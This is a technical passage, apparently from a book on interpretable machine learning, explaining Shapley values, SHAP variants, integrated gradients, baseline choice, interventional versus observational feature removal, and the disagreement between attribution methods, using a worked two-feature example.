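A gradient doesn't divide a prediction among the features. For the small model at $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$, the entries of the gradient add up to 2, but the output is −0.5 and the average output is 0. Other attribution methods require completeness, so they need a rule for dividing the difference between the prediction and the baseline output among the features. In the small model, the rule determines how much of the interaction's −1.5 goes to $a$ and how much to $b$. The two best-known rules, Shapley values and integrated gradients, both come from game theory.

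### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among members who contribute unequally. His setting is a game with a set $N$ of $d$ players and a function $v$, where $v(S)$ is the amount that the coalition $S$ could win without the other players. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the winnings. The Shapley value of a player is the average amount they receive over all possible orders:

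$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before player $i$.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four of these axioms. The shares add up to the winnings of the whole group (efficiency, which corresponds to completeness). Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets nothing (dummy). If the group plays two games, a player's share of the combined winnings is the sum of their shares in the separate games (additivity).

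### Turning a model into a game

To apply the rule to a prediction, the analyst treats the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. $v(S)$ must then be the output when only the features in $S$ are present, but most models need a value for every feature. *shapr* (2025) credits Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko with first using Shapley values to explain predictions, in 2010. They developed a method that fills in the absent features with values from the training data and averages the outputs, which avoids training a separate model for every subset of features.

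The approach became popular as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP as a common framework for LIME and five other methods. All six explain a prediction as a constant plus one score for each feature that is present. Lundberg and Lee argued that only Shapley values give such an explanation while meeting three conditions. The constant and the scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score 0, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before.

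Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that Lundberg and Lee's three conditions are not enough to single out Shapley's rule. Suppose the model is the product $x_1x_2x_3$, all three features equal 1, and absent features count as 0. If the features always enter in the same order, the last one gets the whole output of 1 and the others get nothing. This rule meets the three conditions, but Shapley's rule gives each feature a third. Adding symmetry back to the list makes Shapley's rule the only one that meets all the conditions.

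In the small model $f(a,b) = 2a + 6ab$, two features make four coalitions. Averaging out the absent features gives these values at $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$:

| Features present | Output to average | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2a + 6ab$ | 0 |
| $a$ | $1 + 3b$ | 1 |
| $b$ | $-a$ | 0 |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If $a$ enters first, it adds 1, and $b$ then adds −1.5. If $b$ enters first, it adds 0, and $a$ then adds −0.5. Averaging the two orders gives

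$$\phi_a = \frac{1 - 0.5}{2} = 0.25, \qquad \phi_b = \frac{-1.5 + 0}{2} = -0.75.$$

The scores add up to −0.5, as completeness requires. The rule divides the interaction equally, so $a$ gets its own +1 and half of −1.5, and $b$ gets the other half. $b$ has the larger score in absolute terms, although its partial dependence curve is flat and the linear copy left it out.

These signs are the opposite of those in the gradient, which is −1 for $a$ and 3 for $b$. The score of $a$ compares its actual value with its typical values, both when $b$ is known and when it isn't, whereas the gradient gives the effect of a small change in $a$ while $b$ stays at −0.5. Someone who took the positive score as a reason to raise $a$ would therefore lower the output.

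### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, which is more than a million for 20 features and more than a billion for 30. Each coalition also requires an average over many records. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method reduces the work by sampling random orders of the features instead of using all of them.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP obtains the scores from a regression like LIME's. It switches features on and off, records the average output for each coalition, and fits a linear formula to the results with the weights

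$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}.$$

With four features, a coalition of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a coalition of two gets 0.125, whereas LIME's weights always fall as more features are removed. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the formula must match the average output and the prediction exactly.

For the small model, $\phi_a + \phi_b$ must therefore equal −0.5. Under this constraint, the regression minimises $(1 - \phi_a)^2 + (0 - \phi_b)^2$, and the solution is again $\phi_a = 0.25$ and $\phi_b = -0.75$. The fit is poor, because the formula is off by 0.75 for each single-feature coalition. Scores that add up exactly to the prediction can therefore still be a bad description of how the model behaves when a feature is absent.

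A regression over all the coalitions would take at least as much computation as the original formula, so KernelSHAP samples them when there are many features. Lundberg and Lee report that it reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders does.

TreeSHAP, a later algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, works only on decision trees and on models that add up many trees, but it doesn't need to sample coalitions. It estimates the averages from the number of training records in each leaf, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. When a tree splits on an absent feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it. It tracks all the coalitions together as it moves through the tree, so its running time doesn't grow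 exponentially with the number of features.

For example, take the four-leaf tree that copies the small model. If only $a = 0.5$ is known, the input goes in equal parts to the two leaves for positive $a$, which predict 2.5 and −0.5, for an average of 1. If only $b = -0.5$ is known, it goes in equal parts to the leaves that predict −0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0. The four coalition values, and therefore the scores, are the same as before, although the tree and the formula are different functions.

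### Integrated gradients

Even sampling is slow for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single random order takes 10,000 runs of the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) instead starts from the gradient, which is quick to compute for a network.

The gradient alone can miss an important feature. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of $x$ and 1, the input is $x = 2$ and the baseline is $x = 0$. The output has risen from 0 to 1 because of $x$, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, since the curve has already flattened. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and multiplying by the distance each feature has moved:

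$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, because adding up slopes along a path gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points on the line usually bring the total within 5% of this difference. Users can compare the two and add more points if the total is off.

For the small model with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the slope of $a$ along the line falls steadily from 2 to −1. Its average is 0.5, and $a$ moves by 0.5, so its score is +0.25. The slope of $b$ rises steadily from 0 to 3. Its average is 1.5, and $b$ moves by −0.5, so its score is −0.75. These scores equal the Shapley values because, with a baseline of 0, integrating along the straight line and averaging over the two orders both split a product of two features equally.

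The two rules can differ on other functions. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, which rise from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line between these points, the first feature is smaller, so only it affects the output, and integrated gradients give it the whole increase of 1. Shapley's rule raises the features one at a time and averages over the two possible orders. The output stays at 0 until the second feature in the order is raised, so that feature gets all the credit, and each feature averages one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

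They require implementation invariance, which means that any two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions. Some methods that pass scores backwards through a network layer by layer lack this property. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Lundberg and Lee's version for neural networks, Deep SHAP, is one of them. For the function $x_1x_2x_3$, with a baseline of 0 and all three features equal to 1, Deep SHAP gives the features scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first. The scores reflect how each network computes the product, but a reader who sees only the scores would think that one feature mattered more than the others.

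Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric features equally. Shapley's rule, which averages over several paths, also treats them equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that later proofs single out the straight line using other sets of axioms, but that each proof excludes some methods in advance.

There is also some practical evidence in favour of integrated gradients, as its scores gave researchers something specific to check in two networks. In one, which predicts whether molecules are active against a target such as a protein, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's architecture, which made all atoms of the same type with the same numbers and types of bonds contribute identically. In the other,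 which predicts what type of answer a question calls for, the scores showed that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

### Choosing a baseline

Moving the small model's baseline to $(-1, -1)$, where the output is 4, changes the difference to be explained from −0.5 to −4.5. The slope with respect to $a$ now averages −2.5 along the line and $a$ moves by 1.5, so the score of $a$ is −3.75. The slope with respect to $b$ averages −1.5 and $b$ moves by 0.5, so the score of $b$ is −0.75.

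| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | 4 | −3.75 | −0.75 |

The score of $a$ changes sign and becomes 15 times as large in absolute value, although the model and the input are the same. Both rows are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline. Shapley values also change with the baseline if a single baseline supplies the values of absent features.

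Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline, such as a black image, that conveys no signal and gives an output near 0. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is 0 for any pixel that is black in the picture itself, so that pixel always scores 0. If a network recognises a disease by a black spot on a scan, the spot will get no credit.

The analyst can also adapt the baseline to the reader. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that shares the features she can't change, such as her age. Those features then score 0, and the explanation covers only what she might change. If no single baseline is compelling, the analyst can draw many from the data and average the scores. The scores then add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, but Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no case with that average output. For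 example, a yes/no classifier that approves 30% of applicants has an average output of 0.3, which no applicant receives.

### Two ways to remove a feature

When features are related, averaging out an absent feature can mean two different things. Interventional removal draws the absent features from their own distribution, ignoring the values of the present ones. Observational removal draws them from cases that share the values of the present features. Papers also call these marginal and conditional. Writing $\bar{S}$ for the absent features, the coalition values are

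$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

When only one feature is present, the interventional value is the height of that feature's partial dependence curve. The two formulas agree when features are independent, as they are in the small model.

Suppose again that $a$ always equals $b$ in the data, and that both have a mean of 0. The models $a$, $b$ and $2a - b$ then give the same output for every record. Their Shapley values for the input $(1, 1)$ are:

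| Model | Interventional scores of $a$ and $b$ | Observational scores of $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $b$ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $2a - b$ | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With interventional removal, an absent feature contributes its mean of 0, so each score is the coefficient times the feature's value. With observational removal, knowing that $a = 1$ implies that $b = 1$ and that the output is 1, so whichever feature enters first gets the whole 1 and the other adds nothing.

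The interventional scores correctly describe three different functions, although training may produce one rather than another by accident. The observational scores reflect what the data have in common and can't show which feature a model uses. A lending model that uses race and one that uses a perfect stand-in for race would get identical observational scores.

Software has made the distinction easy to overlook. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values observationally, but KernelSHAP treats the features as independent, so it computes interventional scores. The original TreeSHAP approximates the observational version using the counts in the model's trees. The current software offers both versions, according to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). Two analysts who report "SHAP values" for the same prediction may therefore have computed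 different quantities.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional removal on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's features from the numbers entered into a program. A person's income may be tied to their education, but changing the income entered into the program leaves the education entry unchanged. The inputs cause the output, so measuring the effect of one input means setting it and leaving the others alone. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP by the interventional version, which they used only as an approximation, and estimating the observational version more accurately makes SHAP worse.

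Sundararajan and Najmi object that observational scores can violate the axioms that are supposed to justify them. The dummy axiom still holds for the game, but the game depends on the data as well as the model, so a feature that the model ignores can get credit. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still had nonzero observational scores.

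They also found that tiny changes to the data could erase the differences between the features' scores. If every value in the records is unique, any one feature identifies the patient, so the first feature to enter always gets all the credit. Each of the ten features enters first equally often, so they all receive the same score. This happens when averaging over records that match exactly. Averaging over similar records avoids it, but the analyst then has to decide how similar the records must be, and in their tests this choice changed the scores.

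Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. A rejected borrower wants to know about the bank's model, so her explanation should be true to the model, which calls for interventional Shapley values. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares more about nature than about one fitted model, so the scores should be true to the data, which calls for observational Shapley values.

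To support the first recommendation, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set them to the mean one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed because the log odds are linear in the features. For a linear model, the interventional score is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient and $\mu_i$ the mean, which is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to its mean. The experiment illustrates the definition but doesn't show that real applicants benefit, since most can't change one feature without affecting others.

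For the gene example, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group. The observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they included credit for correlated genes that the regression had dropped. Another option is to change the model. When Chen and colleagues fitted an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes, the interventional scores spread the credit as well.

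Observational scores are harder to compute because the analyst has to model how the features depend on each other, usually without knowing their true distribution, and errors in that second model affect the explanation. Interventional scores avoid this but require the black box's outputs on implausible combinations of features, where it extrapolates. Kumar and colleagues describe how a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real records but gives fair outputs on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates.

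Researchers still disagree about whether to use observational or interventional Shapley values. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an argument that only the observational version is consistent with the axioms of probability. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls that version standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as controversial. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to Chen and colleagues' view that being true to the model is best for most applications, because that view separates the model from the population it affects. The objection is a good reason to study correlations in an audit for discrimination, but the auditor also needs interventional scores to find out which inputs the model uses.

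*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) presents a third version, which uses causal knowledge to account for how changing one feature can change others in the world. In the earlier example of education and default risk, this version could credit education with both its direct effect and its effect through income, and report the two separately. As with causal readings of partial dependence, the causal diagram has to come from outside the model.

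### The link with additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, linear or not, each feature's interventional score equals the value of its function at the input being explained, up to a constant. This holds even if the features are strongly dependent.

Any other model can be written as a sum of one-feature functions and interaction terms. Many such sums are possible, and each way of removing features selects one of them. Shapley's rule then divides every interaction term equally among its features:

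$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

For the small model the terms are $2a$ and $6ab$, so the scores at any input are

$$\phi_a = 2a + 3ab, \qquad \phi_b = 3ab.$$

The formulas explain why the points usually scatter around a curve when an analyst plots a feature's SHAP scores against its values for many records. At $a = 0.5$, the score of $a$ is $1 + 1.5b$, so it ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 depending on $b$. A wide scatter indicates an interaction, as crossing individual curves do. Averaging the scores at each value of $a$ gives the partial dependence curve, $2a$, which again hides the interaction.

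Selbæk and Hammer used such averages to rebuild models' predictions from SHAP scores. With independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, as their theorem predicts. On real data with dependent features, it did better than partial dependence, ALE and LIME. This supports SHAP as a summary of a model's overall behaviour, but the test doesn't measure how well the scores explain an individual case, because it rebuilds predictions only from one-feature curves.

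Bordt and von Luxburg also point out that Shapley values are local only in that they concern one prediction. Contrary to common belief, they do not approximate the model near the input. The scores at $(0.5, -0.5)$, for example, depend on outputs across the whole range of each feature, however far from that point.

Reporting interactions separately is one way to keep them visible. Bordt and von Luxburg define $n$-Shapley values, which give scores to groups of up to $n$ features. With $n = 2$, the scores for the small model's prediction are +1 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and −1.5 for the pair. This is much clearer than +0.25 and −0.75, but a full explanation with ten features could need 1,023 scores. In one of their examples, a random forest that predicts income relied on interactions among many features at once, so a short list of scores would have left out much of its behaviour.

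Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about complexity. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. By this definition, SHAP scores for one prediction are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but they are if the tree is known to be shallow. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a related limit on what attributions can show about a model's behaviour.

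### Objections to Shapley values

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. One of their objections is that the scores depend on which features are treated as players. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of $b$ to the small model's data and explains the prediction with observational scores for all three features. The score of $a$ falls from +0.25 to 0, and $b$ and its copy each get −0.25, so their combined score changes from −0.75 to −0.5. The prediction and the available information are the same as before. Two auditors who include different redundant features can therefore disagree about whether $a$ matters at all.

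Interventional scores don't change if the model ignores the copy, but another objection applies to both versions. When a model multiplies independent features with a mean of 0, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For the product $6ab$ at $a = 1$, $b = 0.1$, both features score 0.3. Kumar and colleagues trace this to the additivity axiom, which they say has less justification for non-additive models. The equal split can be defended, because setting either feature to its mean would reduce the output to 0, so both are equally necessary to the prediction. But the scores don't show that a small increase in $b$ would raise the output ten times as much as the same increase in $a$.

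Kumar and colleagues also doubt that the scores help people decide what to do. Take the model $2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so $x$ scores +2. The output is already at its maximum, so raising $x$ would lower it, but a person might read the positive score as a reason to raise $x$. They cite studies in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP results and still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy, and another experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct.

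Chen and colleagues argue that having two versions of the Shapley value is not a critical flaw, because each is meaningful in the right context. That is a reasonable answer to the dispute about removing features, as long as analysts state which version they used. It doesn't address the objection about products, which arises even when the features are independent and the two versions agree.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) raise a different objection in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, arguing that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They define relevance using logic. A set of features guarantees the prediction if, with their values fixed, no change to the other features could alter it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

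A model with two yes/no features, simpler than their examples, shows how this happens. The output is 3 whenever $s = 1$. When $s = 0$, the output is 4 if $t = 1$ and 0 if $t = 0$. The features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the input is $s = 1$, $t = 1$. Fixing $s = 1$ guarantees an output of 3, whereas fixing $t = 1$ leaves both 3 and 4 possible, so $s$ is relevant and $t$ is not.

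The average output is 2.5. It is 3 if only $s$ is known, 3.5 if only $t$ is known, and 3 if both are. The scores are

$$\phi_s = \frac{(3 - 2.5) + (3 - 3.5)}{2} = 0, \qquad \phi_t = \frac{(3.5 - 2.5) + (3 - 3)}{2} = 0.5.$$

The feature that determines the output scores 0, and the one that makes no difference at this input gets all the credit. The features are independent, so removing them the other way wouldn't help. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no models with any number of features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists related failures, including cases like this one, where a relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one doesn't.

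One reply is that the scores correctly measure something different, namely how learning each feature's value changes the expected output. Someone who doesn't know $s$ should expect a higher output on learning that $t = 1$. Learning $s$ raises the expected output by 0.5 if $t$ is unknown and lowers it by 0.5 if $t$ is known, and these effects cancel. The dummy axiom guarantees a score of 0 only for features that never affect the model's output, and $t$ does affect it when $s = 0$.

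Relevance is also limited as a measure of importance, because it requires a guarantee over every possible input, including combinations that never occur. When the output is numerical, it can make almost every feature relevant. In the small model at $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$, for example, neither feature alone fixes the output, so both are relevant and the definition doesn't distinguish them.

But the reply defends the arithmetic of Shapley values, not the way people usually read them. Many users take a score of 0 to mean that a feature didn't matter to the decision, and the counterexample proves that this doesn't follow. An analyst can check whether $t$ mattered at this input by setting it to 0 while keeping $s = 1$, which leaves the output at 3.

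## Why the methods disagree about the same model

At the input $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$, four views of the small model $f(a,b) = 2a + 6ab$ give these results:

| View | $a$ | $b$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global linear surrogate | +2 | 0 | Which linear formula is closest to the model over all the data? |
| Partial dependence (slope) | +2 | 0 (flat) | How does the average output change if every record gets a new value of the feature? |
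| Shapley value | +0.25 | −0.75 | How much of the gap between this output and the average goes to each feature? |
| Gradient | −1 | +3 | How does this output respond to a tiny change in the feature? |

All of these numbers are correct, yet they differ on the sign of each feature's effect and on which feature matters more. The gradient is the right measure for someone who can change this one input slightly. Partial dependence suits someone who could change $a$ for the whole population, and the Shapley values explain why this output is half a unit below average. The first two rows coincide because the features are independent and their average effects are linear. If the average effect of $a$ were curved, partial dependence would show a curve that the linear surrogate would miss.

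The methods disagree partly because their results are in different units. Shapley values are amounts of output, while the other three rows are slopes. Multiplying a feature's slope by its value minus its average of 0 converts the slope to an amount. The surrogate then gives +1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. The same calculation with the gradient, known as Gradient × Input, gives −0.5 for $a$ and −1.5 for $b$. The gradient and Shapley results for $b$ now have the same sign.

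The remaining disagreement is about the interaction, which contributes −1.5 to this output. The surrogate leaves it out, and Shapley's rule assigns half of it to each feature. Gradient × Input assigns the full −1.5 to each, so its scores add up to −2 although the output is −0.5.

### How often the methods conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all of them thought raw scores from different methods couldn't be compared, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. This person would have trusted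 the model after seeing the first explanation but not the second. Yet opposite signs can both be right, as they are for $a$ in the table.

From these interviews, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top $k$:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_1) \cap \text{top}_k(E_2)|}{k}.$$

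Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The last two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs in the same order.

They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients. For a neural network trained on seven features of the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but it is a lenient measure here because any two lists of the top five out of seven features share at least three. Random lists would score 0.71 on average.

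Agreement was worse for a network that classifies news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of pixels, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regressions. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so the methods produce "differently false explanations". Such errors may explain some of the disagreement, but they alone would be unlikely to produce another pattern in the results. On the tabular data, the gradient and SmoothGrad, which produce slopes, consistently agreed with each other, as did Gradient × Input and integrated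 gradients, which produce amounts. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. This split appeared for every model to which the researchers could apply the gradient methods, including logistic regression.

About two dozen practitioners and researchers then compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions and said which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study is small, and the experimenters selected the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so it can't establish how often conflicts occur. But it suggests that practitioners chose between methods without first deciding which question they wanted to answer.

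### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace the disagreement to the inputs on which each method approximates the model. They show that eight methods all find the linear formula $g$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big],$$

where $x_0$ is the input to explain, $\xi$ is a random change to it and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of those changes. The methods differ in the changes they use and in whether the loss $\ell$ compares outputs or slopes.

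| Method | Changes to the input | The formula matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × Input | Shrinking the whole input very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Shrinking the whole input by any factor from 1 to 0 | Slopes |
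| LIME | Switching off random features, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switching off random features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switching off one feature at a time | Outputs |

Han and colleagues call all of these methods local approximations, although switching off a feature can move an input a long way. The global linear surrogate fits the same scheme if the neighbourhood is the whole dataset. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, two popular ways of making saliency maps, do not fit it.

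They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any formula in the class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error reaches at least $d$. For the small model and linear formulas, $d$ is 6, because even the best formula, $2a$, is wrong by 6 at each corner of the input space. The gradient at the usual input corresponds to the formula $-a + 3b + 1.5$, which is almost exact nearby but gives 5.5 at $a = -1$, $b = 1$, where the model gives −8. The theorem rules out an explanation that is best everywhere, but the neighbourhood in which an explanation fails may not matter to anyone.

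Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery for choosing between methods. It requires an explanation of a linear model to return the model's coefficients. With continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass, while the other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. The test is useful for someone who wants slopes, but it assumes that an explanation should contain slopes. A borrower who wants to know how much her income contributed to a decision needs the coefficient multiplied by her income, usually relative to some baseline.

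Which method performs best can also depend on the test. For a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change indicating a better ranking. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best when the test altered inputs in roughly the same way as its own methods.

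*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making explanation consensus a goal of training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree about a model and reduce the disagreement before deployment. This could spare users some confusion, but explanations that agree can still be wrong, for example if all the methods omit the same interaction.

### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

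Selbæk and Hammer also use their test of rebuilding a model from its curves to score different methods on the same scale. Partial dependence and ALE already give one curve per feature. For SHAP, they group training records into 20 bins by a feature's value and average the feature's SHAP scores in each bin to produce a curve. LIME's coefficients are slopes, so they first multiply each by the feature's distance from its mean. They then add up each method's curves, fitting only a constant, and compare the total with the model's output on new records.

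The experiment covered 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, with random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines as the black boxes. The table below shows the average $R^2$ against the models' outputs on the real data. The last column shows the results with one fitted coefficient per curve.

| Method | Curves added as they are | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
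| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average. Rescaling cut this lead to 0.018, so most of it came from the heights of the curves rather than their shapes. LIME gained the most from rescaling because its regression shrinks the coefficients towards 0.

SHAP did worse than partial dependence on all five designs with independent features, as the theorem implies, but only by 0.005 on average. Dependence between features changes the result because SHAP's scores, averaged over real records, include some of the interaction. In the small model where $b$ copies $a$ in half of the records, averaging the interventional SHAP scores gives the same curves as ALE, and these reproduce more of the model's variance than the partial dependence curves do.

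Selbæk and Hammer also tested how well the rebuilt predictors predict the actual outcomes. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC on actual outcomes |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average) | 0.917 |
| Sum of smooth curves fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
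| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

They take the small gap between 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP and 0.917 for the black boxes as support for using an accurate black box together with explanations. But a linear model scores 0.883, so the rebuilt predictor recovers only 0.012 of the black boxes' 0.034 advantage over it. A readable sum of curves does slightly better than the rebuilt predictor without any black box. Despite the similar scores, the SHAP curves also left about a fifth of the variance in the models' outputs unexplained.

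The test covers only one-feature curves, so it doesn't measure what a method reveals about interactions. Selbæk and Hammer also excluded a dataset on which partial dependence failed badly for one model, because that case dominated the averages. Including it would have widened SHAP's lead.

### Quality scores that prefer damaged explanations

Researchers have proposed many numerical measures of explanation quality, which might help settle disagreements between methods if they were reliable. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of these measures, along with their own, by deliberately damaging explanations. They either added increasing amounts of noise to the curves or shuffled each curve's values, so that the effects no longer matched the right feature values. A sound measure should give the intact explanation a better score than the damaged one.

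Faithfulness correlation, which compares the scores with how the output changes when features are replaced by their means, chose correctly 98% of the time on average. The rebuilding test did no better than this older measure, at 97%. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, scored 96%.

Complexity and sparseness usually rated the damaged explanations above the undamaged ones, and were right only 32% and 35% of the time, respectively. Both measures give better ratings to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and noise tends to make an explanation look more concentrated by inflating some features' scores at random. A third measure, infidelity, compares the feature scores with the effects of small random changes to the input. It usually rated noisy curves below the undamaged ones, but rated shuffled curves above them about 65%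 of the time.

Complexity and sparseness were not designed to measure faithfulness, so the result is a reason not to use them that way, rather than a flaw in their definitions. Damaging curves in particular may also favour the rebuilding test, but no measure of faithfulness should score a shuffled curve above the original.

### Checking methods against a readable model

When a model is readable, an analyst can compare an explanation of it with importances computed directly from its formula. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, using data from 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. They trained an explainable boosting machine to identify people who had reported a heart attack. This type of model adds up one-feature curves and a limited number of two-feature interactions.

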